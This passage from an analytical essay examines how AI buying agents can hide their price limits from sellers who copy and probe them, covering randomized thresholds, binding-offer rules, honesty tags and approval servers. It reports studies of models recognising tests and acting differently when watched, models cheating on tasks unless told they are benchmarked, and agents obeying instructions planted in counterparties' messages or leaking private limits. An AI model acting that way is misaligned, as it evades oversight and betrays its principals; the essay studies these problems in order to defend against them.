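The simplest way to randomize is to add noise to each answer. Suppose an agent has a limit of $70 and adds a new random amount to it, up to $10 in either direction, every time it receives an offer. A seller spends $1.10 to test $70 on a copy 100 times. If the copy accepts about half the time, the seller knows the limit to within about $1.

Fresh noise also fails in the live interaction. The agent accepts $79 only 5% of the time, but even without a copy, a seller who can repeat the offer has a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts.

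The agent should draw one threshold per purchase and keep to it, so that repeating an offer gets the same answer. But if the agent already contains the threshold when a counterparty copies it, the counterparty can find the threshold by running a binary search on the copy. The live agent therefore needs a stored threshold that its copies don't have.

Even then, a seller who can make several live offers can start at $100 and come down a dollar at a time until the agent accepts. The seller then finds the threshold almost exactly, and the buyer gets the surplus in the last column of the table of rules above. To keep the $40, the agent has to answer one binding offer per purchase and then stop negotiating with that seller. With the uniform threshold from $40 to $100, the principal should instead let the seller come down, because that raises the principal's average surplus from $15 to about $30.

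### Binding the draw to the live deal

Kovařík and colleagues note that an AI may have a source of randomness that a simulator can't predict. Physical devices can generate random numbers from electronic or quantum noise. If the live machine uses such a device to draw its threshold only after the seller makes a binding offer, nobody, including the agent, can know the threshold beforehand. A copy on another machine would get different numbers.

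If the threshold depends on a public random number, such as one that a website publishes every minute, a seller who knows the agent's rule can wait for the number, work out the threshold and then make an offer. To prevent this, the agent should use the first number published after the offer becomes binding.

Another method is to calculate the draw from a secret key and a one-time transaction number. The key sits in separate hardware or on a server that accepts requests only from the live agent. A standard function called a keyed hash combines the key with the transaction number to produce a number u between 0 and 1. The result looks random to anyone without the key, but the same key and transaction number always give the same u.

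The agent then uses a formula to turn u into a threshold. For the rule with the 10% margin, the formula is 40 + 18/u, with a minimum threshold of $60 and a maximum of $100. If u is 0.5, the threshold is $76. If u is 0.2, the formula gives $130, so the threshold is $100.

A seller with a full copy of the agent but not its key can run the copy with a key of its own, but this reveals only how likely each threshold is. The threshold must also depend on the transaction number. If it depended on the key alone, it would be the same in every deal, and sellers could work it out from past purchases.

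The transaction number should identify the purchase, not the conversation. Otherwise a seller could offer $100, break off after a refusal and start again with a new number. If the agent accepts that price 30% of the time, at least one of five attempts would succeed 83% of the time. If several sellers are bidding for the same purchase, the agent should use the same draw for all of them, or they could coordinate and try one after another.

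The server that holds the key also has to refuse test questions. It should take only binding offers, check that the transaction is real, and return only "accept" or "refuse". If it returned the threshold itself, that number would end up in the conversation, where the company hosting the agent could read it. For the same reason, a marketplace that hosts both sides shouldn't hold the key. (An auditor who has the key can recalculate each draw afterwards.)

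### Why a language model shouldn't make the draw

Telling a language model in its prompt to "accept offers of $80 half the time" is not enough. Models are very bad at following such instructions, even though they choose their words partly at random.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the probability was 49%, the models answered "0" almost every time. At 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in two of 100 attempts. Raising its temperature, which makes output more random, had almost no effect. In a more realistic problem, the models often worked out the right odds but then failed to follow them.

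Newer models have the same problem. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to choose between two letters with a given probability, testing nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. When the probabilities of the two letters were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in only 6 of 960 replies, when it should have done so about 166 times. When Qwen3.8, an open-weight model, reasoned before answering, its average error rose from 9 to 18 percentage points.

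If an agent treated acceptance odds this way, it would accept any price with odds above 50% and refuse the rest. The rule that accepts a price p with probability 20/(p − 40) would become a fixed limit of $80. A seller could find that limit with seven probes and ask for $80, leaving the buyer $20 instead of $40. The threshold drawn uniformly from $40 to $100 would become a fixed limit of $70, and the buyer would keep $30, twice what it would get from a properly hidden draw. The principal could not tell from the prompt that the agent was using a fixed limit.

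Showing a model its earlier choices doesn't help much, because most models in Foster's experiment then balanced their choices too evenly. When Gemma 4 had to choose each letter half the time, all 48 of its ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each. A seller who watched several purchases could predict when such an agent was due to accept a high price.

An external source of random numbers largely fixes the problem. When Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, their average errors fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0. Perfect randomizing would have produced errors of 1.3–2.5 points in samples of this size. Yang and Zhang found that models also got the odds right when they wrote code to draw the number.

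But a model may not use the tool if doing so is optional. Foster also had the models play a game in which a predictable player loses money. When one prize was four or eight times the base amount, Gemma 4 requested a random number in only 7% of its decisions. Models often calculated the right odds but then reasoned their way to a single choice instead of randomizing. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it ought to flip a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". Even with the tool available, an opponent who had studied a model's earlier replies could earn about 4% to 14% more than it should against four of the six models. Foster found no significant gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

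In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025), five models played a game in which choosing at random is an optimal strategy. Each model was given a random choice every round, so it didn't have to generate one. The weaker models ignored these choices, while the stronger ones followed them mainly when they were told in the prompt that random play was optimal. Against weaker opponents, the stronger models often stopped following the random choices to exploit their opponents' habits.

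Developers should therefore have ordinary code decide whether to accept an offer. The code can draw the threshold, compare it with the offer and return "accept" or "refuse", while the model handles the conversation. The model never sees the threshold, so it can't leak it or reason its way into abandoning it.

### Adding noise to a whole negotiation

So far the agent has only answered a final offer. Any offers it makes itself can also reveal its budget. Rani tested whether adding noise to these offers would hide the budget from the predictors that had estimated it correctly about 82% to 83% of the time.

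Rani's buyer starts with a low offer and raises it towards its budget over three rounds. The protected version adds a random amount to each offer, with the most noise in the early rounds. If the result is above the budget, the agent offers exactly its budget. With this noise, the predictors' accuracy fell to between 33% and 40%. Always guessing the middle of the range would have been right about 10% of the time.

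With the noise, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and negotiations took about 43% longer. The final price also rose from 89.0% to 90.8% of the buyer's budget. For a buyer with a $5,000 budget, that means paying $4,540 instead of $4,450. Rani reports this increase as a small improvement in the value of the deals, which seems to be a mistake. With four times as much noise, the predictors' accuracy fell to 26.5%, but the buyer paid 95.4% of its budget.

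Rani's goal is a version of differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what someone can learn from published results. In negotiation, it requires two buyers with similar budgets to make any given series of offers with nearly the same probability. One buyer's probability can be at most e^ε times the other's, plus a small allowance δ, where e is about 2.718. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, the probabilities can differ by about 11%, apart from δ.

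The formal guarantee is much weaker than the test results suggest. Rani's formula gives ε = 20 for the last round alone, because the noise is smallest there. An offer could then be 485 million times as likely from one buyer as from the other, so the guarantee provides almost no protection. It also assumes that the agent caps its offers at a public figure, but the agent in the experiments capped them at its private budget.

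The test results don't carry over to probing either, because Rani's adversary only watches a negotiation and can't influence it. One version of the adversary adapted to the noise, but its accuracy was only 34.1%. Rani warns that an adversary who links several negotiations by the same agent could learn more, and leaves active probing for future work.

A seller with a full copy could find the budget in minutes. It would refuse every offer until the last round, when the agent's offer before noise is its full budget. About half the time, the noise would push the offer above the budget, and the agent would offer its budget instead. After a few runs, the seller would see the same highest offer repeat, and that offer is the budget. Capping offers at a public figure, as Rani recommends, would remove this giveaway, but the seller could still estimate the budget by averaging the last-round offers over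 many runs. To prevent that, the agent's final offer would have to depend less on its budget.

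## Refusing hypothetical offers

Binary search works because a test offer commits the seller to nothing, even if the copy accepts it. To prevent this, the principal can have the agent answer only binding offers, which the seller must honour if the agent accepts. If a seller asks "would you pay $80?", the agent replies that it will consider $80 when the seller makes a binding offer.

Under this rule, a seller who asks about $50 may find that it has sold the item for $50. To learn about buyers with high values it has to ask high prices, and those lose sales. When buyers' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, a seller whose cost is $40 earns $9 on average by asking its best price, $70. Asking $90 earns $50 from one buyer in ten, or $5 on average. Finding out whether a buyer would pay $90 therefore costs the seller $4, while putting the same question to a copy costs about a cent. (As with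 a random threshold, the agent has to stop after one binding offer per purchase.)

If the rule works, the seller goes back to asking $70, and a buyer who values the item at $100 keeps $30 instead of $1. The rule also doesn't hurt the buyer with sellers who make only firm offers, whereas a posted limit loses some deals with them.

When an agent refuses hypothetical offers, its principal loses the benefit of exploratory talk. Suppose early delivery is worth $20 to the buyer and costs the seller $5. Two people would discover that gap by asking each other questions, but a seller facing this agent has to guess. The agent could discuss features but not prices. However, in Alavi and Nozari's shopping dialogues, the features an agent asked about were enough to reveal roughly what its consumer would pay.

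### What silence reveals

An agent can reveal its threshold by which questions it answers. Suppose it says "no" when a price is too high, but declines to comment when the honest answer is "yes". The seller will soon learn to treat "no comment" as "yes" and find the threshold in the usual seven probes.

Silence can reveal information even when nobody designs it to. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed the unravelling argument in the early 1980s. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains it with firms that can disclose or withhold information. The firm with the best news discloses it, so investors conclude that the silent firms have something worse. The firm with the second-best news then has a reason to disclose too, and so on until every firm has done so. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing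 that one model has lower lifetime costs. By the same logic, a wary customer assumes the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out.

The argument requires statements that the audience can trust. A person who says "I'd never pay $80" may be bluffing, but a copy's refusal to pay $80 is good evidence that the live agent would also refuse, because both run the same program.

A buyer's good news is that its value is low. Suppose the seller tests every buyer's copy at $80, and the copies with values below $80 say "no" while the others stay silent. The seller's best price is then $60 for those that said "no" and $80 for the silent ones. Buyers with values between $60 and $80 gain from having answered, and the buyer with a value of $100 pays $10 more than if nobody had answered. Still, buyers have less reason to answer than in Milgrom's case. They gain only from vague answers like "less than $80",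 because a seller with no rivals who learns a buyer's exact value will charge that amount.

If every agent refuses every hypothetical offer, a $50 buyer and a $100 buyer respond identically, and the seller learns nothing. A few exceptions do little harm. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. Buyers can't treat this seller's silence as proof of low quality, because the seller may have nothing to report. Similarly, if 80% of agents refuse all hypotheticals and the other 20% say "no" to $80 when they can, the seller's best price for silent agents is $72.50. If only half refuse all hypotheticals, that price rises to $80, the same as if none did. Refusing hypotheticals therefore works best as a default that a company sets for all its customers' agents.

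The refusals also have to be identical. If a model takes longer to refuse $90 than $150, or words its reply differently, the seller can learn from the difference. Ordinary code should therefore reject hypothetical offers before the model reads them.

### An offer that may not be real

A prober can get around the rule by showing the copy a message that looks exactly like a binding offer, along with whatever paperwork the agent expects. An agent that knows this has to decide whether to accept an offer that may be a probe.

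Let r be the probability that the offer is real, p its price and v what the item is worth to the principal. Let D be how much a refusal would lower the later real price if the offer is only a probe. For example, if the seller will ask the live agent for $70 after a copy of it accepts $70, but for $50 after a copy refuses, then D is $20.

If the offer is real, refusing it loses v − p. If it is a probe, refusing saves D. So the agent should refuse when

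r(v − p) < (1 − r)D.

With v = 100, p = 70 and D = 20, this becomes 30r < 20(1 − r), so the agent should refuse when r is below 0.4. In general, the cut-off is D/(v − p + D). The closer the price is to the item's value, the surer the agent has to be that the offer is real before accepting.

| Price offered | Refuse if the chance that the offer is real is below |
|---|---|
| $50 | 29% |
| $70 | 40% |
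| $90 | 67% |
| $99 | 95% |

The inequality assumes that the principal cares only about the average result, and that refusing a real offer means going without the item. If a rival sells the same item for $75, refusing a real offer of $70 costs the principal only $5, and the cut-off rises from 40% to 80%. The inequality also assumes that the agent will get and accept a real offer after the probe.

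A copy that cares only about the deal in front of it would accept $70 whatever the value of r. To refuse, it has to care about what the principal will pay in a later conversation that it won't take part in. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* similarly assumes that simulated agents care about their simulated world only through its effect on the real one.

An agent that is always unsure whether an offer is real behaves like one with a lower limit. If r is always 0.5 and D is $20, the agent accepts prices up to $80. A prober will find this limit and ask for it, which leaves the buyer $20 instead of $1. This protects the buyer only if the live agent is as unsure as the copy. If the live agent can tell that an offer is real, it will accept $99, and a prober who can show a copy the same evidence will learn this in advance.

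### One policy for every copy

So far r and D have been fixed numbers, but both depend on how the agent's other copies behave. Suppose 30% of sellers ask for $70 without probing. The other 70% first test one copy at $70, then ask the live agent for $70 if the copy accepted and $50 if it refused. The agent can't tell a probe from a real offer.

If the agent always accepts $70, the buyer keeps $30 every time. Per 100 purchases, the agent and its copies see 170 offers of $70, and 100 of them are real. That makes r about 0.59, which is well above 0.4, so by the inequality, the agent should accept.

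If the agent always refuses $70, the buyer loses the deals with the 30% of sellers who don't probe, but still gains $50 from each of the rest. That averages $35 per purchase, which is better than the buyer would do if the agent always accepted. The agent and its copies now see only 100 offers of $70 per 100 purchases, and 30 of them are real. So r is 0.3, and by the inequality the agent should refuse. The inequality supports whichever policy the agent already follows, so an agent that decides offer by offer can get stuck with the worse one.

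Game theorists know this kind of problem from the absent-minded driver, which Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver needs to take the second of two exits to get home, but the exits look alike and he won't remember whether he has already passed one. In Futility Closet's *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (2016), the first exit is worth 0, the second 4, and driving past both 1. A plan to exit would get him 0, because he would take the first exit, and a plan never to exit would get him 1, so he plans never to exit. But when he reaches an exit, he reasons that it is equally likely to be either one, so leaving seems to be worth 2. He appears to have a reason to abandon his plan even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect.

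The driver does better by choosing at random. If he leaves with probability one-third at each exit, he averages 4/3. He also has no reason to change this plan on the road, provided he treats his behaviour at the other exit as given. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so the chance that he is at the first is 3/5. Leaving is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, and driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry conclude that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent.

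A copy that a prober keeps resetting faces the same problem as the driver. The driver has no reason to deviate from his best plan, but the $70 example shows that he can also have no reason to deviate from a bad one. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* includes an example in which standard methods settle on a policy that no small change improves, although it is arbitrarily worse than the best one. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem. In the paper's experiments, though, the standard methods found the best policy in every case where the best policy was known. A principal choosing between a few price limits can compare the average result of each.

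The difference between deciding offer by offer and choosing a policy matters most against a careful prober. Suppose the seller asks about each price five times and takes the majority answer. If the other four copies accept, one refusal changes nothing, so D is zero and a copy that decides offer by offer always accepts. A policy determines all five answers, so it can change the majority.

If the agent can't distinguish probes from real offers, its policy has to treat them the same. Refusing hypothetical offers then adds nothing, and the principal still has to choose a limit and stick to it.

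*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* studies agents that can't tell whether they are simulated. Two agents watch a simulation of themselves before they act. The simulated agents may first watch a simulation of their own, and so on, with perhaps a 1% chance of stopping at each level. The paper proves that this is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly. The agents can therefore cooperate where they would otherwise betray each other, much as a buyer in a ratchet model refuses an offer now to get lower prices later. This fails if there is only one level of simulation, because agents who have watched a simulation know that they are real. The result also allows unfair outcomes, since one agent can extort the other by threatening betrayal. Both agents also have to agree to the arrangement, and a prober's target never does.

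### Proving that an offer is real

It would be better for the agent to know which offers are real. Sellers could sign their offers, pay deposits or go through a live check with the principal's server. All three help in the live interaction, but a prober with a full copy of the agent can get around each of them.

A digital signature shows who wrote an offer. The seller signs the offer with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But a seller can sign many genuine offers and show them only to copies of the agent. Each offer is binding in principle, but the copy cannot send it to the principal, who could enforce it.

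A language model also can't easily check a signature by itself. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that no known method lets a model do this in a single pass through its network. The model has to use an outside tool, and a prober running the copy can supply the tool's output.

The seller can leave a $60 deposit with an escrow company and forfeit the money if it backs out of the sale. This makes false promises expensive in a real negotiation. But the copy learns about the deposit only from a message, which the prober can forge. If the deposit is refundable, the prober can pay a real one and show the receipt to every copy. A receipt that states the purchase, the price and the expiry date at least prevents the seller from reusing it for other offers.

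The live check is the strongest of the three. The agent sends a new random number to the principal's server. If the seller has submitted the offer, the server signs the number together with the price and returns the result. A recording of an earlier reply won't match a new number or a new price. But the agent needs the server's public key to check the reply, and a prober who can edit the copy can replace that key with its own and impersonate the server, or delete the check.

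These methods all fail because a full copy includes the part that does the checking, and the prober controls that part. A live check avoids this problem only if the server supplies something the agent needs to answer the offer, such as a random threshold drawn with a secret key, so that a copy with the check deleted cannot answer.

Checks that a prober could fake in principle may be too hard to fake in practice. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* compares two ways for AI agents to make a donation. If each agent is a small program that outputs a number and a trusted third party makes the payment, the agents can't tell a simulation from a real interaction. If the agents have to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, whoever simulates them has to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

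A buyer's agent could likewise check its principal's bank account, email and calendar before it accepts an offer. If replicating these services raised the seller's set-up costs in the earlier example from $5,000 to $10,000, the seller would need about 1,120 buyers to recover them instead of 560. This would deter a small shop but not a large retailer.

### Honesty tags

Most counterparties who probe an agent don't have a full copy of it. If a seller only has an account with the model's provider, the provider controls what reaches the model and can reserve a special marker for real offers.

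Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops this idea for a different purpose, which is to let AI companies make credible offers to their own models, such as an offer to pay a model for evidence that it is misaligned. Companies constantly test models with invented scenarios, so a model has good reason to doubt any such offer. The draft is a sample policy in which an imaginary company, MAGMA, promises not to deceive its models in any statement between a designated pair of "honesty tags". It builds on Lukas Finnveden's proposal for a single "honesty string", which Redwood Research published.

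Several measures are meant to make the tags trustworthy:

- MAGMA removes the tags, and strings that resemble them, from everything that customers send. Only designated administrators can use them.
- It trains its models to recognise the tags and to distinguish them from near-copies with different spacing or capital letters.
- It logs every authorised use, and a compliance officer reviews the logs and publishes a report each quarter.
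- Where possible, it includes internal discussions of the policy in the models' training data, and it doesn't remove evidence of violations.

There are two exceptions. False statements between tags may appear in a model's initial training data, so that the model sees how people really discuss the policy. MAGMA may also test a model with false tagged statements if the model has to withstand any input and the company can't filter out the tags, but it must then train that model not to trust them.

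The provider of a bargaining agent could do something similar. Sellers would submit binding offers through a gateway, which would check them and add the marker. If a seller typed the marker into an ordinary session, the provider would remove it. The copy would then refuse every offer, so the seller would learn nothing about its threshold.

This protection disappears if the prober has the model's weights, because the prober can then insert the marker itself. Forethought's draft recognises a similar problem, and says that if many people use a model in ways the company can't filter, the company should train the model to understand how weak the enforcement is. But a bargaining agent that knows the marker is unreliable has to estimate r again. Whoever runs the gateway can also misuse it, and logs would help expose the misuse but wouldn't prevent it.

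Forethought also considers whether a company should publish its tags. Publishing them would give models more evidence that the policy is real, but would make it easier for outsiders to misuse the tags. The company could instead publish only a hash, a scrambled fingerprint that anyone can compare with the real tag. But the model would need an outside tool to compare them, and the company could fake the tool's output.

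The honesty policy conflicts with behavioural experiments, in which researchers put models in invented situations to see what they do. If researchers can tell a model anything, it has no reason to believe a sincere offer, or even to believe that the policy it has read about is the real one. But if models always keep the policy in mind, researchers can't study how a model behaves when it believes that it is human or that a reckless company trained it.

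Forethought proposes a compromise in which the models customers use understand the policy, while researchers can experiment on versions that don't. Researchers still can't make false offers of cooperation to those versions, except to models that have to withstand any input. In the draft, Forethought calls this compromise a current best guess and leaves parts of it unfinished. Redwood Research argues that behavioural experiments are too valuable to give up and suggests leaving the honesty string out of them.

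That solution doesn't work well for a bargaining agent that answers only marked offers. Without the marker, the developer sees nothing but refusals. If it puts the marker on fake offers, the marker stops meaning that an offer is real. One way out is to test the agent with real offers for cheap items, so that every marked offer is true. Redwood Research proposes something similar, which it calls "honest tests", in which a company gives a model a real choice to learn what it values. For a bargaining agent, a few hundred $10 purchases would cost a few thousand dollars, but they might not show how it handles a $10,000 one. (Outside auditors face further difficulties.)

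### How well models recognise tests

Without reliable proof that an offer is real, the agent must judge for itself. Developers have begun to measure how well models can tell tests from real use, mainly because this affects whether safety tests can be trusted. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests have to allow for AI systems that understand their situation and reason strategically about it.

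The most useful figures come from OpenAI, because they cover both tests and real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that newer models spot artificial tests more easily. It draws on a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The study compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

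An agent can use these rates to estimate r. Suppose a prober makes seven probes for every real offer, and the agent sees an offer that it doesn't suspect is a test. If the agent notices 83.7% of tests and mistakes 4.6% of real offers for tests, the offer is real with probability 0.954/(0.954 + 7 × 0.163), or about 46%. That is just high enough for the agent to accept $70 in the earlier example. With the worst figures from each range, 57.0% and 23.5%, the probability is about 20%, so the agent should refuse even offers that raise no suspicion.

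False alarms are also expensive. If the agent refuses every real offer it mistakes for a test, and each lost deal costs the buyer $30, the average loss is between $1.38 and $7.05 per purchase. By comparison, probing cost an average of $5.80 in the earlier example, where one seller in five had a full copy.

A prober can also keep trying until a fake offer works. If the copy spots and refuses nine out of ten fakes, a prober who tries 22 versions has a 90% chance that at least one will fool it. If that version's price is below the copy's threshold, the copy accepts, and the prober learns which version to use for the rest of its search.

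Recognising a test doesn't guarantee the right response either. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. Infobae adds that the test and real cases matched only approximately. A bargaining agent could similarly mistake a probe for a test of its helpfulness and give a full answer.

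Written reasoning may understate how often models suspect a test. Anthropic said its Mythos 5 model had significant awareness of being evaluated and didn't always put it into words. For a later model, Mythos 5.2, it used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts showed the model treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 32%, 35% and 36%. cheema criticises Anthropic for not saying how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The figures cover only tests, so they don't show how often the model mistakes real use for a test.

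A small experiment suggests that a single sentence can change how a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the results very tentative. If a sentence can make a model act as though it is being tested, a prober may be able to write one that makes it act as though an offer is real.

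None of these studies tested bargaining, where probes are probably harder to recognise. According to Infobae, models detect synthetic data, inconsistent replies from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. A seller's probe may contain none of these, since the seller can word it exactly like the offer it will later make to the live agent.

Developers may also not want their models to act on such suspicions. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. An agent that turns down good offers because they look like tests is not behaving consistently. A better approach is for ordinary code to check for the provider's marker or the server's signature and ignore offers that have neither, because the code applies the same rule whatever the model suspects.

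## Keeping the reservation price out of the agent

A copy can't reveal a number that the original agent never had. Suppose an item is worth $100 to the principal. The principal can tell its agent to open at $45, give it authority to agree to anything up to $60, and have it escalate any higher offer for a decision. The principal keeps the $100 figure to itself, or stores it on a separate server that returns only "approve" or "refuse". A seller who copies the agent's weights, prompt and code won't find the $100 in any of them.

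In Project Deal, by contrast, the agents' prompts drew on what participants had said they would charge and pay. Anthropic mentions sellers' minimum prices as well as their asking prices in its footnotes, so the prompts probably contained many reservation prices. Once trading began, the agents couldn't consult anyone, which Anthropic says isn't how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world. One buyer's agent announced that it had up to $100 for a bicycle, the entire budget Anthropic had given each participant. The seller's agent asked for $75 and settled for $65, but a tougher seller might have held out for more.

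### Telling the agent to keep quiet

A simpler option is to put the limit in the prompt and tell the agent not to reveal it. This does nothing against a seller who can read the prompt, and it doesn't work well in live conversation either.

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) gave groups of three to seven agents 200 tasks to settle by discussion, such as agreeing on how to connect renewable energy to a power grid. Each agent had private facts that affected its preferences. In one version, the prompt listed the facts that the agent must not disclose and the penalties for disclosing them. GPT-5 still leaked 25.0% of these facts, Claude Opus 4.1 leaked 31.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7%. Without the list, the figures were 35.1%, 35.7% and 56.0%.

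Most of these leaks were hints. With the list, GPT-5 fully disclosed only 5.0% of its secrets. But even a hint can weaken a buyer's position, since a seller who hears that the buyer is under urgent pressure can hold out for a higher price. Models that leaked more also tended to satisfy more of the tasks' requirements, so secrecy may have made agreement harder. The models date from 2025 and the agents were supposed to cooperate, so the results are only a rough guide to how a current agent would protect a price limit.

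The counterparties in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* were more hostile. A language model played strangers who probed, flattered and pressed 13 models for information or concessions. Nine models usually followed their principals' legitimate requests. In new scenarios, models from this group leaked a private fact in 18% of conversations and a private limit in 9%. Three other models leaked in 1% of conversations and never revealed a limit, but they failed to carry out a legitimate request in 82%.

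The researchers also wrote seven rules for the prompt. One told the agent to keep its public offers strictly inside its limit, for instance by offering $2,500 when the ceiling is $2,600. In a single run, the rules cut Qwen3-32B's overall failure rate from 25% to 12%, but raised GPT-5-mini's from 44% to 76%. When further training reduced leaks, it tended to increase refusals.

Liu tested instructions similar to this section's design, except that the prompt still contained the true limit. In one scenario, Ethan has a hospital bill for $5,450. His agent may agree to pay up to $2,650 without asking him, must ask about anything between $2,650 and $3,600, and must never agree to more than $3,600. Across 17 open-weight models, agents stated the limit to the other side in 2% to 80% of negotiations. All but one model revealed their limits more often than they broke them. Even Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which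 disclosed its limit in only 2% of negotiations, told one internet provider that its client would file a complaint unless she got at least $145, and she got exactly that amount.

Liu's basic prompt didn't say that the limit was secret. A checklist that said so made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B, the only model Liu tried it on. The share of negotiations in which it disclosed something confidential fell from 54% to 49%. The rules from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* reduced that share to 35%, but the share that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. Liu also tried a code check on binding steps, which cut steps taken without the necessary approval from 12% to 2%. It didn't reduce disclosures (57%, compared with 54% without it) because it checked only the agent's actions, not its messages.

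An agent can't reveal a limit it was never given. Keeping the limit outside the agent also helps when the principal changes it. In some of Liu's scenarios, the principal tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. An approval server can apply a new limit to the next request, even if the agent no longer takes the change into account. The code check is still necessary because an agent that ignores its instructions could otherwise accept $80 without requesting approval.

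### A purchase with $60 of authority

Suppose a seller with a cost of $40 has a full copy of the agent. The seller uses binary search to find that the copy accepts $60 and asks for approval at $61. The seller then poses as the principal. The copy accepts the offer if the seller answers "approved" and rejects it if the seller answers "refused". The seller now knows what the agent will do in either case, but not how the real principal will answer.

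Before it ran the copy, the seller thought the item was worth between $40 and $120 to the buyer. It now assumes that no principal would authorise an agent to pay more than an item is worth, so it narrows the range to between $60 and $120. Asking for $60 would earn it $20 for certain. If a refusal ends the negotiation, asking for a higher price p would earn it (p − 40)(120 − p)/60 on average, which peaks at $26.67 when p = $80. So the seller asks for $80, the agent escalates, and the principal approves and keeps $20.

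With the value kept out of the agent, the buyer keeps $20, the same as if the seller had never had a copy. If the copy had revealed the $100, the buyer would have kept only a cent. A firm limit of $60 would have left the buyer $40, but keeping the value out of the agent only restores the seller's uncertainty and doesn't make the principal more committed to a limit.

### Limited authority as a commitment

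Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argues that a negotiator can gain from having less authority. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to its buyer. A board of directors authorises an agent to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more", and the directors can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows all this and hasn't already committed to a higher price, the buyer gets the house for $16,000.

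For this to work, the instructions have to be hard to change and the other side has to be able to see that they are. Schelling gives the example of trucks with signs saying the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock. A thief who believes the sign has no reason to threaten the driver.

An agent that can message its principal is like an agent whose board will meet on request. If the principal never approves more than $60, the agent has a firm limit, as described under posted terms, and the principal loses the deal with a seller whose cost is $65. If the principal will consider paying more, it can make that deal, but sellers with lower costs will also ask for more.

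Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that in the basic case, instructions can't commit an agent if the other side can't see them. Suppose the seller asks for $80 without knowing the agent's instructions. The principal's best choice is an agent that accepts $80, so the seller expects to meet one. A secret order to refuse anything above $60 wouldn't change the seller's price and would only lose the sale.

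Katz's result assumes that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that everyone knows some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent. When these conditions fail, as Katz thinks they typically will, terms written only to address incentives or risk can also commit the agent. A company might similarly cap all its buying agents at $60 to limit losses from fraud or software errors. A seller who learned of the cap would have good reason to believe it, since the company didn't invent it to win this negotiation.

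A copy lets the seller see the agent's instructions, so they are no longer secret in Katz's sense. But the seller still can't see what the principal will approve.

### What escalation reveals

The seller can find the authority limit in the copy and may be able to work out the item's value from it. If the principal always sets the limit at 60% of an item's value, a limit of $60 reveals a value of $100. It is safer to base the limit on the market price, or to round it down to one of a few standard amounts. In up to 20% of negotiations, Liu's models also revealed the amount they could accept without asking.

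The agent can reveal more by how it escalates. In an example from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, an agent selling a used car promises to check with the owner, then adds that she seems "pretty motivated". To avoid this, ordinary code should send the same message whenever the agent escalates, such as "I need approval for that price." The approver should return only a yes or no, because a reason such as "too close to my limit" would enter the agent's conversation, and later copies of the agent would contain it.

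Response time is another clue, as it is when an agent refuses hypothetical offers. If the principal approves $65 within a minute but thinks about $95 for three hours, the seller can tell that $95 is close to the limit.

The biggest leak is the answers to approval requests, because whoever gives them knows the value. If the approval server answers questions about any price, six questions are enough to find a value between $60 and $120 to the nearest dollar. The agent may ask these questions on the seller's behalf. One of Liu's models asked its principal to approve amounts that nobody had offered in 27% of negotiations, and the others did so in at most 7%. The models also followed instructions hidden in the other side's messages in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them, so a seller could try to plant a series of prices for the agent to ask about.

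A full copy may also include the password that the agent uses to reach the server, and a seller could use it to query the real server without negotiating. This server should therefore respond only to binding offers, like the server that draws random thresholds, and should require a signature from a key in the live agent's hardware.

### Limiting the answers

A seller can still learn from binding offers by starting high and lowering the price. Suppose the principal approves any price below the item's value, and the agent will still pay $60 after a refusal. The table shows the seller's best prices and the average surplus for buyers with values spread evenly from $60 to $120.

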